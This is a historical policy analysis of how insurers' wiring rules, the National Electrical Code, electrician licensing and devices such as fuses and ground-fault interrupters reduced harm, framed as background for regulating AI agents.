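# Professional norms and technical safeguards in the spread of electricity, cars and amateur radio, and what they imply for AI agents

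## The question and how the historical record can answer it

Electric power, the motor car and the radio transmitter all passed from specialists to the general public within a few decades of one another, starting in the 1880s. People wanted them at home, and all three could hurt strangers who had not accepted the risk. Bad wiring started fires that spread to the house next door, and live wires and faulty appliances could give fatal shocks. Cars hit pedestrians and each other. A transmitter on the wrong frequency, or with too much power, could drown out other people's signals, including a ship's distress call.

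Between 1900 and 1930, the number of registered motor vehicles in the United States grew from 8,000 to nearly 27 million, and annual road deaths rose from 36 to 31,204, according to the Federal Highway Administration's *Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities, 1900* (2026).

Governments, insurers and professional bodies responded with rules, and engineers responded by changing the devices. How much did each response reduce harm, and how far did one depend on the other? Ordinary people can now run AI agents, which are AI systems that take a goal, plan, and act through software tools with little or no human supervision. These agents can also harm strangers, and whether the earlier rules and design changes would work on them depends on why those measures worked.

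Two writers have also looked to electricity for lessons about AI, in a 2022 draft essay on the Effective Altruism Forum based on about two weeks of research. They said they had no background in history, and one of them thought it more likely than not that the draft contained an important error. The essay is mostly about how the early rules came about and hardly covers how much harm they prevented.

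### Two kinds of control

An institutional control is a rule, duty or incentive that acts on people or firms, such as a licence, a wiring code, a professional standard or an insurance condition. A technical safeguard is a feature of the device or system that prevents or limits harm, such as a fuse, an airbag or a cap on a transmitter's power. Workplace safety has a similar division. *Hierarchy of Controls*, a guide from the CDC, the US public health agency, ranks engineering controls (barriers, ventilation, changes to equipment) above administrative controls (training, job rotation, restricted access) because administrative controls take constant effort from workers and supervisors. "Institutional control" is a broader term than "administrative control" because it includes controls imposed by insurers, courts and licensing boards as well as by the employer.

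Rules about who may do something come in three grades, which people tend to confuse: registration, certification and licensing. Registration requires people to give their names to an authority before they start. This helps the authority find them if something goes wrong, but it turns hardly anyone away. Certification is optional proof of skill. Anyone may do the work, and customers can decide whether to insist on a certificate, as is generally the case with American car mechanics. A licence, the only one of the three that keeps people out, is permission that a person needs before acting at all. In most US states, someone who wires houses for pay without one is breaking the law.

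Controls on people and safeguards in devices are hard to separate in practice. Engineers may invent a device, a code may require it in houses, and a law may be why people leave it switched on. It is then more useful to ask which step technology and regulation were each responsible for than to ask which of them reduced the harm, since the second question has no good answer.

### A model with three factors

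A simple formula separates the steps:

**share of harm avoided = effectiveness × installation × use**

Effectiveness is the share of harm that the safeguard prevents where it is present and working. Installation is the share of homes, cars or radio sets that have it. Use is the share of occasions on which an installed safeguard is working, because someone has switched it on, fastened it or not disabled it.

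Some evidence supports keeping these apart. Kahane, in *Lives Saved by Vehicle Safety Technologies*, drew on decades of evaluations by the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator. The effectiveness of the main car safety devices stayed quite stable from one evaluation to the next, while the number of lives they saved varied a good deal with how many vehicles had them and how many miles those vehicles travelled.

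Suppose that portable heaters would start 1,000 house fires a year if none had a safety switch, and that a switch that cuts the power when the heater tips over prevents 80% of these fires when working. Suppose also that a quarter of heaters have the switch, and that it works half the time because it trips on thick carpet and owners respond by taping it down. The share of harm avoided is then 0.8 × 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.10, or 100 fires a year.

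Each factor can be changed separately. A new switch that was 96% effective would prevent 120 fires. A product rule that put the old switch into three quarters of heaters would prevent 300. A redesign that ended the false trips, so that nobody taped the switch down, would prevent 200. The rule and the redesign together would prevent 600, which is 500 more than at the start, though the rule alone adds only 200 and the redesign alone only 100. The other 200 come from the combination, and no calculation can assign them to one or the other. Kahane faced a version of this problem when he estimated the lives saved by safety devices in cars. His calculation removed the devices from modern cars, newest first, and he points out that a different order would give the same total but could divide the credit differently.

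Engineering sets the first factor, which limits what any law can achieve. If a switch is 80% effective, no law can make it prevent more than 800 of the 1,000 fires. Institutions often set the other two factors. Even a strict rule can take years to show its full effect, because old equipment stays in service. In 2012 every new American car had electronic stability control, which brakes individual wheels to stop a skid, yet Kahane reports that only 20% of the cars on the road had it. Use can change much faster. The largest gains in his series came in the mid-to-late 1980s, when states passed laws requiring people to wear the seat belts already in their cars.

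The formula tends to overstate a safeguard's benefit, because the people who most need the safeguard are often the last to have it. Smoke alarms are an example. A working alarm cuts the risk of dying in a home fire by 60%, according to the fire-association figures in Firehouse's *Latest U.S. Smoke Alarm Data Reinforces Critical Importance of Fire Prevention Week* (2024). Nearly every US household owns an alarm, but 16% have none that works, according to a survey reported in NFPA's *Make Smoke Alarms Work For You* (2024). Multiplying 0.60 by 0.84 suggests that alarms prevent about half of the deaths that would otherwise occur. If fires struck all homes equally, though, the 16% of homes without a working alarm would account for about a third of the remaining deaths, and Firehouse reports that they account for most of them. Dangerous fires must therefore be concentrated in those homes, and on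 these figures alarms prevent less than 43% of the deaths that would otherwise occur.

### Active and passive safeguards

The third factor depends heavily on how much the user has to do. In the early 1960s the American physician William Haddon began to call a protective measure "active" if it required much action from individuals and "passive" if it required none. In *Advances in the Epidemiology of Injuries as a Basis for Public Policy* (1980), Haddon treated the two as ends of a scale and argued that public health agencies had consistently had more success with measures nearer the passive end. For example, closing swimming pools to prevent polio meant changing children's behaviour every summer, whereas a vaccinated child was protected without changing anything. Baker and Haddon (1974), in *Reducing Injuries and Their Results*, gave a simpler example, in which purifying the public water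 supply is passive and telling people to boil their water is active.

In the formula, a passive safeguard raises use to nearly 100% but does not by itself increase installation. It moves the burden from the user to whoever has to build in the safeguard, and they may object. Haddon described more than twelve years of conflict in the US government over whether to require carmakers to provide automatic crash protection. He was not a neutral observer, since he ran the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which insurers fund.

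Haddon also claimed that protection from electrical injury came almost entirely from passive measures, such as insulation, fuses, circuit breakers and keeping high-voltage lines out of reach. He gave no figures. The claim is plausible, but it can't settle the question in favour of engineering, because fuses and insulation were installed in houses partly because of rules such as the National Electrical Code.

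### What a fall in deaths can show

Raw totals are a poor measure of danger when a technology is spreading. US road deaths rose from 13,253 in 1921 to 50,894 in 1966 because people drove far more, but deaths per 100 million miles driven fell from 24.08 to 5.50.

The choice of denominator matters too. The National Safety Council's *Car Crash Deaths and Rates* reports that total deaths rose by 966% between 1913 and 2023, while deaths per vehicle fell by 95%. Deaths per head of population peaked in 1937 and have since fallen by 56%. A rate per mile shows how risky a given journey is, while a rate per person shows how much harm a society tolerates. The rate per person is closer to what a pedestrian cares about, because pedestrians are no safer if the rate per mile falls only because other people drive more.

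Even when the right rate is used, a fall that follows a law may have another cause. The classic case is Connecticut, where road deaths reached 324 in 1955, a record for the decade. On 23 December that year, Governor Abraham Ribicoff announced that anyone convicted of speeding would lose their licence for thirty days on a first offence. Deaths fell to 284 in 1956, and Ribicoff claimed that the policy had saved forty lives.

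Campbell and Ross, in *The Connecticut Crackdown on Speeding*, went through the rival explanations. The weather might have been kinder, or the new cars better. Deaths per mile were falling anyway over the long run. Publicity about the 1955 toll might have made drivers careful. The figures might simply have bounced, as small numbers do. Officials might have changed how they counted, which is a real hazard with public records: Prussian suicides jumped by 20% in a year when the national civil service took over the record-keeping from local police. (American road deaths have the same trap in them. For 2023 the National Safety Council's count is almost 3,900 higher than the Federal Highway Administration's.)

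Regression to the mean was the explanation that most troubled Campbell and Ross. The governor acted because 1955 was an unusually bad year, and a more ordinary year tends to follow a bad one whatever anybody does. Deaths fell in 1956 by less than half as much as they had risen the year before. They also fell that year in all four neighbouring states used for comparison, and Rhode Island's death rate fell by more than Connecticut's. But Connecticut's rate kept falling through 1959 while Rhode Island's climbed back, which regression does not readily explain. Campbell and Ross concluded that there was no unequivocal proof that the crackdown caused the decline. The gap in the later years makes some effect seem likely, but there is little evidence that the crackdown saved the forty lives the governor claimed.

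The national figures should be read with the same caution. Deaths per 100 million miles fell by 77% in the 45 years before Congress passed its vehicle-safety law of 1966, and by 78% in the 58 years after. The rate had also risen from 4.92 to 5.50 between 1961 and 1966, so this law too followed a period of worsening safety. The long decline is therefore not evidence that the law worked, though these figures don't show that it failed either.

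Officials still link falling death rates to their own policies, as the governor did. NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Announces Record-Low Traffic Deaths & Fatality Rates in 2025* reported a 2025 rate of 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles alongside the department's work with police and its crackdown on unqualified truck drivers. The Federal Highway Administration table shows that the rate fell every year from 2021 to 2024, before those policies.

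Devices are easier to evaluate than laws. NHTSA's analysts could compare cars of the same model built just before and just after the maker added a device, with similar drivers on the same roads. A law usually takes effect for everyone in a state on the same day, which leaves no such comparison group. The evidence for technical safeguards is therefore generally better than the evidence for institutional controls, and this may be part of the reason devices appear to work better. Kahane also calls his own total of lives saved hypothetical, because without the devices the public might have demanded stricter licensing or lower speed limits, which would have saved some of the same people.

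### Accident, carelessness and misuse

Harms also differ in their causes, and a control that works on one kind may do nothing for another. An accident here means harm that happens even though everyone took ordinary care, such as a fire started by a hidden flaw in a cable. Carelessness means skipping a precaution that the person knew or should have known about, as the heater owner with the tape did. Deliberate misuse covers people who intend harm and people who knowingly break a rule because it suits them.

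Training and examinations address ignorance and some carelessness, but they do little about people who know the rules and ignore them. Connecticut had many such drivers, and suspending their licences did not physically prevent them from driving. As a share of the state's suspensions, arrests for driving on a suspended licence rose from almost zero before the crackdown to some 4 to 6% afterwards. Tougher policing may explain part of the rise, but Campbell and Ross suspected that many more people evaded suspension than were caught, because people needed their cars to get through the day.

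Some technical safeguards work regardless of the driver's intent. Baker and Haddon observed that airbags and well-designed guardrails save lives in crashes caused by a drunk, inexperienced or suicidal driver, or by a burst tyre. Airbags protect the people inside the car, but not pedestrians. Other safeguards work only as long as the owner leaves them in place. A power limit inside a radio will restrain a careless operator, but someone who wants to jam a distress frequency can open the case and remove it. The CDC guide lists resistance to tampering among the marks of a good engineering control. Most totals of fires and road deaths combine accidents, carelessness and misuse, so a control can lower the total without reducing deliberate misuse.

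## Electrical fires: insurers, wiring rules and product testing, 1881 to 1911

Fire insurers were the first to regulate electric wiring in American buildings, because they paid when wiring burned a building down. Thomas Edison, who was selling a lighting system of generators, cables and lamps, tried to reassure them. On 6 May 1881 he wrote to the New York Board of Fire Underwriters, an association of the city's insurers, that his system was "absolutely free from any possible danger from fire", even next to the most inflammable material. O'Reilly's *Electricity for the Entertainment Electrician & Technician*, which quotes the letter, reports that New England had at least 23 electrical fires by the end of that year.

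*125 and Counting* (Earley, 2021) also gives the number 23, but as a count of mills. It reports that the Associated Factory Mutual companies, a group of insurers owned by their policyholders, had electrical fires in 23 of the 65 New England mills they insured. That is more than a third, but Earley gives no dates, losses or count of fires from other causes. The 65 mills were probably only those with electric light, because 65 looks too low for the total insured. By 1896 the group covered about $700 million of property, according to the minutes of the National Conference on Standard Electrical Rules, a meeting of insurers and electrical firms in New York. Spread over 65 mills, that would be nearly $11 million each. The figure suggests that early installations were dangerous, but it is too vague to be a baseline for measuring later improvement.

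In January 1882, the Edison Electric Light Co complained in *Bulletin #1* that the many fires from its competitors' arc lamps had prejudiced insurers against electric light in general. An arc lamp makes light with a continuous discharge between two carbon rods, and it can drop glowing bits of carbon. Edison sold incandescent lamps, in which a filament glows inside sealed glass.

By then the New York Board of Fire Underwriters had adopted its first rules, on 19 October 1881. Its *Text of 1881 "Code"* has only five. Wires had to have 50% more conductivity than the lamps needed. The heat a wire gives off equals its resistance times the square of the current, so for the same current this margin cut the heat by a third. Wires also needed a double coat of approved insulation and had to be 2½ inches apart for incandescent lamps and 8 inches apart for arc lamps. Arc lamps needed glass globes, closed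 at the bottom to catch falling carbon. A building that took its current from outside needed a shut-off at the entrance, but no rule required a fuse.

Many insurers knew little about electricity. In November 1881 Edw. N. D. Payne wrote to Edison for information because he was about to lecture California's underwriters on the hazard of electric lighting and knew nothing about it. Edison noted on the back of the letter that he would supply whatever Payne needed, so the lecture would draw on information from the man whose product the underwriters had to judge.

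In Britain the first national rules came from engineers. A labourer at Hatfield House had died after touching bare wires on a garden wall, and in December 1881 the Pall Mall Gazette printed *The Dangers of the Electric Light*, which urged local authorities to copy the New York rules and insurers to act if the authorities would not. In May 1882 the Society of Telegraph Engineers and of Electricians appointed a committee that included the physicists William Thomson (later Lord Kelvin) and William Crookes. The committee produced 21 rules in less than six weeks. The society's *Rules and Regulations for the prevention of Fire Risks* (1882) required fuses, which are strips of metal that melt and break the circuit when the current is too strong. It also capped the temperature of any wire at 150°F and limited voltages to protect people from shock. The committee thought that the chief dangers were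 ignorance and inexperience, and that skilled electricians were the best protection. But the society could only recommend its rules, while the New York insurers could put pressure on anyone who ignored theirs.

### How insurers enforced a wiring rule

In New York, an owner who wanted electric light had to apply to the Board for permission. The application listed the number and kind of lamps and came with a three-foot sample of the wire and an electrician's certificate of how much current the wire could carry. The Board's surveyors then checked the installation, and the rules required wires to run where the surveyors could see them. If the work was good enough, the Board issued a form approving it. In May 1883, Edison wrote to the Board asking for a copy of that form.

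The penalty for failing was loss of insurance. In August 1883 the New York Board of Fire Underwriters complained that two of Edison's own premises lacked fire precautions. There had been a fire the night before, and the Board recommended that all insurance companies cancel their policies on the property. Two days later Edison replied that he was making the changes at one site and would soon ask for an inspection, and that he had passed the complaint about the other to a colleague. The faults were in chimneys and waste storage, but the Board could make the same threat over bad wiring. The threat was strong because the Board addressed every company at once, so an owner could not easily switch to a less demanding insurer.

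Insurers could also adjust their prices. At the 1896 conference, Frank Ford, who represented the street railways, described a pamphlet that combined requirements for power stations with a schedule of charges, presumably premiums. He did not say how much a station saved by complying, so it is hard to tell how far price alone led anyone to change their wiring.

The Associated Factory Mutual Fire Insurance Companies' *Rules for Installing Electric Light and Power Apparatus* offered member mills a contract clause requiring electricians to follow the code and use only fittings from the insurers' approved list. The mills had good reason to cooperate because they owned their insurer, which could bill them for extra money after a bad year. However, Atkinson (1900), in *The Prevention of Loss by Fire*, reported that no company in the group had needed to do so since 1850. Mutual ownership reduces moral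 hazard, the weaker incentive to take care when someone else will pay, because a careless mill's losses fall on its fellow members, who then have an interest in inspecting it.

All of this depended on the owner wanting insurance and the inspector knowing about the work. William Brophy, a Boston inspector who had also worked for insurers, told the 1896 conference that his trouble came from people who did cheap work without notifying anyone and then hid it, not from legitimate electricians. Some of them told customers they had the fire department's permission to string telephone wires across the street and took the money, and the city had to pull the wires down.

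Inspectors also sometimes followed rules too literally. James Ayer, a delegate of the power companies, complained that inspectors had insisted on glass and porcelain tubes in breweries, where the workmen kept breaking them and only iron pipe would last. Brophy admitted a similar problem with a rule he had written himself. It required a shut-off switch where the wires entered a building, and his inspectors applied it so strictly that switches ended up in cellars that firemen could not reach during a fire.

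City law could reach people whom insurers could not. By 1896 Massachusetts required every city to appoint an inspector of wires, and Pittsburgh's ordinances put the city's authority behind the insurers' rules. Morris Mead, who ran Pittsburgh's inspections, did not want rules that amounted to polite requests ("Please, will you").

### Wires, fuses and pipes

Most of the early wiring rules dealt with heat. Current warms a wire, and a wire that is too thin for its current can char its insulation or set fire to the wood beside it. The heat rises with the square of the current, so doubling the current produces four times the heat. A rule can prevent overheating by requiring thicker wire, which has less resistance, or by limiting the current. Thicker wire costs more, and the 1896 delegates argued about how much extra copper the added safety justified.

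The engineer Arthur Kennelly, whose measurements were the basis for the standard tables, explained the choice. He considered a wire safe if a person could keep a hand closed around it, which is possible up to about 50°C. On a 30°C summer day, the wire could therefore warm by 20 degrees. The power companies' code and the Factory Mutuals' code allowed a rise of only 10 degrees, which limited the thickest standard wire to 175 amperes. Because the temperature rise is proportional to the square of the current, allowing 20 degrees would permit about 41% more current. Kennelly estimated roughly 50% more. The National Board of Fire Underwriters, the insurers' national association, had already raised its limit for the same wire to 218 amperes.

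The National Board of Fire Underwriters' *National Electrical Code* of 1897 limited that wire to 210 amperes with rubber insulation and 312 with weatherproof insulation. A note explains that the limit for rubber was lower because heat slowly spoils it, not because of fear that the insulation would catch fire. The thinnest wire that the code generally allowed indoors could carry 12 amperes with rubber insulation.

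Fuses cut off unexpectedly high current, such as that caused by a short circuit, and the 1897 code required a fuse or an equivalent device in each lead from the common types of generator. Charles Scott of the electrical manufacturer Westinghouse pointed out in 1896 that fuses and wire sizes had to be considered together. If the fuse on a 175-ampere wire must melt before the current reaches 175 amperes, the everyday load has to be much lower, perhaps half, or the fuse will keep blowing. A reliable fuse would let the same wire safely carry a larger everyday load. Better fuses could thus make it safe to adopt a rule that was cheaper to follow, as long as the rule still made sure that the fuse matched the wire.

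The code combined several protections. Electricians had to treat every wire as bare, however good its insulation, and keep it an inch from pipes and other metal. Where a wire passed through a wall or floor, it needed a tube of glass, porcelain or similar material. Electricians had to make joints firm before soldering them, so that the solder only preserved a connection that was already sound. These safeguards are mostly passive, since the people in the building don't have to do anything, but they depend on careful work by the electrician that is later hidden behind plaster.

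Conduit, the pipe that carries wires through a building, caused the longest argument at the conference. The existing rules called for pipe with an insulating lining. Alfred Stone, an architect, complained that this tied builders to two or three patented products and made concealed wiring so expensive that many owners went without electricity. Several delegates thought well-insulated wire in plain iron pipe would do. William Merrill, who spoke for the insurers, asked how an inspector could be sure that the inside of a pipe had no rough edges that could cut the insulation. Another engineer wondered whether plain pipe might be safer, because a fault inside it would draw a heavy current and blow the fuse at once. Francis Crocker, a professor at Columbia, thought only long experience could settle the question.

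### Merrill's laboratory

Merrill had studied electrical engineering at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and then worked as an inspector for Boston's fire insurers. He proposed that they test electrical products before the public could buy them, but they turned him down, according to Underwriters Laboratories' authorised history, *Engineering Progress* (2016). At the Chicago World's Fair of 1893, miles of new wiring ran close to buildings made of plaster and jute, and the insurers considered refusing to cover the fair. They brought in Merrill to inspect it and agreed to cover it, partly because of his inspections.

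Sources disagree about how well the fair's wiring performed. UL Research Institutes' *Our History* states that the fair ran without a major electrical fire, while Earley writes that the front of the electrical display frequently caught fire. Both could be true if the fires were small. Either way, Merrill got his laboratory, above a fire patrol station in Chicago, with $350 of equipment and modest support from two regional insurers' associations. He ran his first test there on 24 March 1894. The business incorporated as Underwriters' Laboratories in 1901.

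Manufacturers had wanted this kind of endorsement for years. In May 1883 Edison wrote to William A. Anderson of the New York Board asking for a statement that the insurers knew of no fire caused by his system, which he hoped to print in his catalogue. Anderson refused because of a rule, though Edison's reply shows that both men thought the Board should drop it. A laboratory could give manufacturers a better endorsement because it based its approval on a test of the product rather than on a lack of known fires.

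Product listing, which means publishing the names of products that have passed testing, also made wiring rules easier to enforce. An inspector on a building site cannot test a switch's insulation, but he can check whether the switch is on a list. Merrill told the 1896 conference that the rules should give inspectors as few duties as possible. Brophy objected to naming brands in the rules. Separate lists met both concerns, because the code could call for an "approved" fitting and leave the names to a document that was easier to change. The Factory Mutuals revised theirs every quarter. A supplement to the National Board of Fire Underwriters' *National Electrical Code* of 1899 listed fittings so that electricians would know in advance what the insurers would accept.

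This gave the insurers a lot of power over manufacturers. A company with a new device needed their approval to reach much of the market, and some of its established competitors had helped pay for Merrill's laboratory. The Factory Mutuals promised to approve unlisted devices freely if they were reliable, which would have helped newcomers, but the insurers still decided what counted as reliable.

### One national code

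The insurers and the electrical industry had tried to agree on rules once before. In August 1890 they met at Cape May, New Jersey, and set up a joint bureau, whose committee wrote a national code. The bureau's president never convened it again. Insurers went on amending the rules without the industry, and the versions increasingly differed.

Earley counts five incompatible American codes by 1896, but the conference minutes suggest that the delegates had five sets of rules in front of them, three American and two British. There was still plenty of confusion. William Hammer, who chaired the conference, said that five separate bureaus passed judgement on electrical work in New York City alone. The president of the power companies' association complained that his members often had to throw out stocks of material because a rule had changed.

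The conference opened on 18 March 1896, and its delegates proposed a permanent body in which manufacturers could speak but not vote on the rules. According to Stone, the strongest supporter of this restriction on the planning committee was from a commercial electrical company. The industry still had some influence because the power companies kept a vote through their association.

Some delegates worried more about rules that were too strict. Francis Jones of the Postal Telegraph Company warned that expensive standards would "stagnate the whole business", as he said the Board of Trade, a British government department, had done in London. He added that if nobody built shops and put in wires, there would be no money to pay insurance premiums, which was a good argument to put to insurers. Jones gave no figures for London, though, and Kennelly told the meeting that the newest Board of Trade rules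 let a wire warm by about 17 degrees, against 10 or 14 in the American codes. The American codes were therefore stricter on the important matter of wire size. Jones may have had older or different British rules in mind.

The organisers sent a draft to 1,200 people in the United States and Europe for comment, Earley writes, and the conference then voted unanimously to recommend the result to its member associations. The 1897 *National Electrical Code* was a model code, written by a private body and binding only where an insurer or a city chose to apply it. The insurers' electrical association ran the code until 1911, when the association dissolved and the National Fire Protection Association (NFPA) took over. Merrill became the NFPA's president that year.

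### Deaths from street wires

Insurers had much less reason to act when electricity killed people without burning anything, because fire policies did not cover those deaths. On 11 October 1889 a lineman named John Feeks died in a tangle of wires above a Manhattan street, in front of a crowd. New York State had ordered the wires underground in 1884, but the companies had left many of them up. After Feeks's death the mayor, Hugh Grant, ordered crews to cut down unsafe wires. The companies got an injunction, and when a court lifted it that December, the crews began chopping down poles.

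In *Dangers of Electric Lighting* (1889), Edison argued that burying the wires would not make high-voltage current safe. He described a fault in his own underground cables, at only 110 volts, that had melted several feet of iron tubing and the paving stones above it, and asked readers to imagine the same accident at a higher voltage. Edison was attacking competitors who used high voltages, but his objection has some merit, because buried cables still have to come up into buildings. Burying the wires did keep them away from people in the street and very probably saved lives, though it is unclear how many.

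An 1898 law set Boston a quota of two miles of streets, or 10,560 feet, to clear of wires. *Document 42*, a report of the city's Wire Department, records that the city chose 10,615 feet, 55 more than the law required. Officials could check whether a quota of this kind had been met, but it gave them no reason to do more.

The 1896 debate also showed the difference between protecting property and protecting people. Brophy's department in Boston was responsible for accidents to people as well as fires, and he would not allow bare high-voltage bus bars, the thick metal strips that distribute current at a switchboard. Merrill replied that 80% of the country's plants had uncovered bars and would be hard to change. The 1897 code allowed bare bars, though it protected workers in some other ways, such as insulated platforms around dangerous machines. The main rules against shock in the home, including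 the current requirement for interrupters, came much later.

### Did the rules reduce fires?

The rules probably worked, but no figures from these years isolate their effect. A good test would compare the number of electrical fires per wired building before and after the rules, and with the number in similar buildings where nobody enforced them. The mill figure has no later count to compare it with. Merrill told the 1896 conference that insurers' statistics showed more burn-outs from current leaking into pipes and other metalwork than from any other cause. Those statistics helped the insurers decide which rules to write, but could not show whether the rules worked. *Engineering Progress* credits Underwriters Laboratories with preventing "untold thousands of injuries and deaths" but offers no calculation for the organization's early decades.

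The records of fire causes were not neutral either. In June 1883 Edison wrote to his employee Charles Chinnock, passing on a suggestion from the underwriters' secretary that Edison's men go to every fire in the district to make sure nobody blamed their wires. Edison's men may often have been right that the wires were not at fault, but a supplier that sends people to argue its case at the scene will tend to lower the recorded count of electrical fires, whatever the true number.

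An installation's long survival was also weak evidence that it was safe, as Merrill understood. Several delegates defended plain pipe by pointing to old installations, including the Dakota apartment building in New York, whose wiring had run for about twelve years with little trouble. Merrill answered that he knew of two high-voltage wires that had hung under the same metal staples for eight years without an accident, and that this was still bad construction.

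Other changes also make a simple comparison over time misleading. As incandescent lamps replaced arc lamps, one source of sparks would have become rarer even without a code. Electric light also replaced gas and oil flames, which started fires too, so a city could have more electrical fires but fewer lighting fires overall. The strongest evidence for the rules is physical, since a correctly sized fuse cuts off excessive current and thicker wire runs cooler. In the three-factor formula, the effectiveness of these safeguards was probably high, but nobody measured how many buildings had them or how many owners kept them in working order.

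Enforcement could fail even in a large city with its own rules. In December 1903 a fire at Chicago's Iroquois Theatre killed about 600 people. The trade magazine Western Electric (1905) reported that a spark from an arc lamp on the stage started the fire, and blamed lax enforcement more than any gap in the wiring rules. It added that probably nobody would have died if the exits, stage flues and fire-fighting equipment had been in order. Chicago responded by rewriting its rules for arc lamps and theatre wiring.

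## Electric shock: licensed electricians and the ground-fault interrupter

Protection against electric shock in American homes came later than the rules against fire and took two main forms. Most states began to require electricians to hold a licence, on the theory that trained people leave fewer dangerous faults. And from 1971 the National Electrical Code required ground-fault circuit interrupters (GFCIs) in a growing number of places in the home. A GFCI cuts the power when current leaks out of a circuit, for instance through a person. The two controls overlap, since a GFCI can save someone from an electrician's mistake, but it can also save someone from an accident no electrician could have prevented, such as dropping a hair dryer in the bath.

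### What the licence requires

Requirements vary by state, but the usual route to becoming an electrician takes about four years. Each year an apprentice spends at least 144 hours in class and 2,000 hours working under supervision. The apprentice then takes a written examination on electrical theory, the National Electrical Code and local building codes. Most states require master electricians to have at least seven years' experience or an engineering degree. Only about a tenth of apprentices' class time is explicitly about health and safety, though knowing the code also matters for safety.

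In 1992, 37 states and the District of Columbia licensed electricians at the state level. By 2007, 44 states did. Others, including New York and Illinois, left licensing to their cities. State laws also differed in strictness. Arizona required an apprenticeship, a written exam, a practical exam and continuing education, while Alaska required only the apprenticeship.

Licensing can make customers safer by training electricians and keeping out people who can't pass the exam. It can also make electricians scarcer and more expensive. Svorny (1997) pointed out in *Licensing, Market Entry Regulation* that if high prices lead people to do their own electrical repairs, there may be more house fires, including fires that threaten the neighbours. Economic theory doesn't settle which effect is larger.

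### More electrocutions in strict states

The best-known evidence against licensing electricians is Carroll and Gaston's *Occupational Restrictions and the Quality of Service Received* (1981), which compared American states and found more accidental electrocutions where licensing was stricter. According to Fung, in *Licensed to Kill?*, the seven strictest states had up to ten times the national average. The usual explanation is that more people do their own wiring where electricians are scarce. Empower Mississippi's *Does occupational licensing protect the public?*, which argues for looser licensing, says electrocutions were higher where licensing had reduced the number of journeymen, the electricians who have finished an apprenticeship. The same research found that shops sold more plumbing supplies per house where plumbers were scarce.

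The plumbing result makes it plausible that people do more of their own work when tradesmen are hard to get, but it doesn't show that this work killed anyone. Stokes's *Electrician Licensing In Missouri* nevertheless presents it as established fact that strict licensing makes electricians more expensive, so householders do more of the wiring themselves and get hurt more often.

A comparison between states can't support a claim that strong. States with strict rules may also have more farms, more outdoor work near power lines or older wiring. Svorny warned that spurious correlation is common in research on licensing, and that studies of quality, including Carroll and Gaston's, rely on proxies for it. The electrocution rate is a poor proxy for the quality of electricians' work because it also includes deaths such as that of a farmer who lifts a metal pipe into an overhead line.

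The reported size of the difference is a further reason for doubt. Even on the generous assumption that half of all electrocutions came from people doing their own electrical work, the death rate from such work would have to be 19 times the national average to raise a state's total to ten times the average, with everything else unchanged. If the share was a fifth, the rate would have to be 46 times the average. It is hard to believe that a licensing law could have so large an effect. Chance probably contributed in small states. At the national rate of the 1970s, a state with half a million people would average two or three electrocutions a year, so a few extra accidents would change its rate a lot.

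The causation could also run the other way, if legislatures tightened their rules after a run of deaths. There is some evidence against this from 1992 to 2007, when electricians' injury rates did not predict which states would adopt licensing. But that test covered a later period and few states, and it used injuries to workers rather than householders.

Do-it-yourself work kills some people. *Electrocutions Associated with Consumer Products* (Hanway and Siddiqui, 2017), a US Consumer Product Safety Commission study of death certificates, found that deaths involving appliances most often happened while the owner was trying to repair the appliance. But electricians' licences mainly concern the wiring of buildings, and someone with a broken washing machine would usually call an appliance repairer. Household wiring accounted for only 21 of the 445 product-related deaths reported for 2004 to 2013,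 although that count leaves out most people who touched installed wiring directly. The high price of electricians may well cause some deaths, but probably not enough to explain the pattern between states.

### Electricians' own injuries

Kleiner and Park (2010), in *Occupational Licensing and Injuries and Death in Construction*, asked the narrower question of whether licensing makes electricians and plumbers safer at work. They used confidential federal records of injuries and deaths from 1992 to 2007. To measure strictness, they gave each state a point for each of five requirements: a minimum age or level of education, an apprenticeship, a written exam, a practical exam and continuing education. They found that licensing had little influence on death rates.

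In 2014 the two economists published a fuller analysis of the electricians. It compared each state with itself before and after its rules changed, and allowed for national trends. This design is better than Carroll and Gaston's because it removes the effect of lasting differences between states, such as climate or the amount of farming. Local licensing was associated with wages about 12% higher. They found no systematic effect on how often electricians were injured, how long they were off work or how many died.

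That result is weaker than it sounds, because licensing changed little during the period. The average state score rose only from 2.11 to 2.38 out of five. Seven states moved to state licensing, two of them (Iowa and Massachusetts) in the final year. In one version of the calculation, a state licence was associated with 0.85 fewer deaths a year per 10,000 electricians, with a standard error of 0.88. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 2.6 fewer deaths to 0.9 more, at a time when the national rate was often below 2. The data are consistent with licensing preventing most of these deaths or making the work more dangerous.

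The injury results were also unstable. States that added requirements reported more injuries, perhaps because licensed firms keep better records. Continuing education reduced the time electricians spent off work in the 2010 report but increased it in the 2014 analysis.

Even with a precise answer, we would know little about customers' safety, because electricians get hurt by the conditions they work in. Contact with overhead power lines caused 18% of their deaths, and lifting and falls from ladders were the most common causes of their non-fatal injuries. A careless electrician can finish a job unhurt but leave a loose connection that shocks a tenant ten years later. Records of workplace deaths would not include the tenant, or a homeowner who died doing a job they might have hired an electrician for if electricians charged less. To measure customers' safety, researchers would need to link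 shocks and fires in homes to the people who did the wiring.

### England's Part P and America's midwives

England regulated electrical work instead of licensing electricians. Part P of the Building Regulations, which took effect in England and Wales in 2005, brought electrical work in homes under building control. Householders may still do their own wiring, but they must notify the local authority of riskier jobs and pay for a check. They can avoid this by hiring an electrician who belongs to an approved scheme and can certify the work. In 2013 the government shortened the list of jobs in England that need notification.

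In principle Part P deals with the do-it-yourself problem directly, because it covers amateurs too. But it is hard to tell how many lives it saved, because few people died from faulty house wiring even before 2005, the rule took effect everywhere on the same day, and people who ignore it don't report doing so.

Research on licensing in other occupations has had mixed results. In a 1990 Federal Trade Commission staff report, Cox and Foster concluded that licensing often raises prices and that many of its restrictions do not appear to improve quality. The Institute for Justice's *Appendix C* lists 29 studies of licensing and quality, of which five found a benefit, three found harm, twelve found no effect and nine had mixed results. The institute campaigns against licensing, which may have influenced how it chose or labelled the studies. Many of the studies also measured things that have little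 to do with physical danger, such as flower arranging and the ratings of tour guides.

The strongest evidence that licensing can save lives comes from midwifery. *Occupational Licensing and Maternal Health* (Anderson, Brown and colleagues, 2020) covers the years 1900 to 1940, when 22 American states began to require midwives to be licensed. The laws came in at different times, so the paper compares death rates in states with a new law against those in states without one. Licensing was associated with a 7 to 8% fall in maternal deaths, or roughly 50 fewer deaths per 100,000 live births, from a rate of about 700 at the time.

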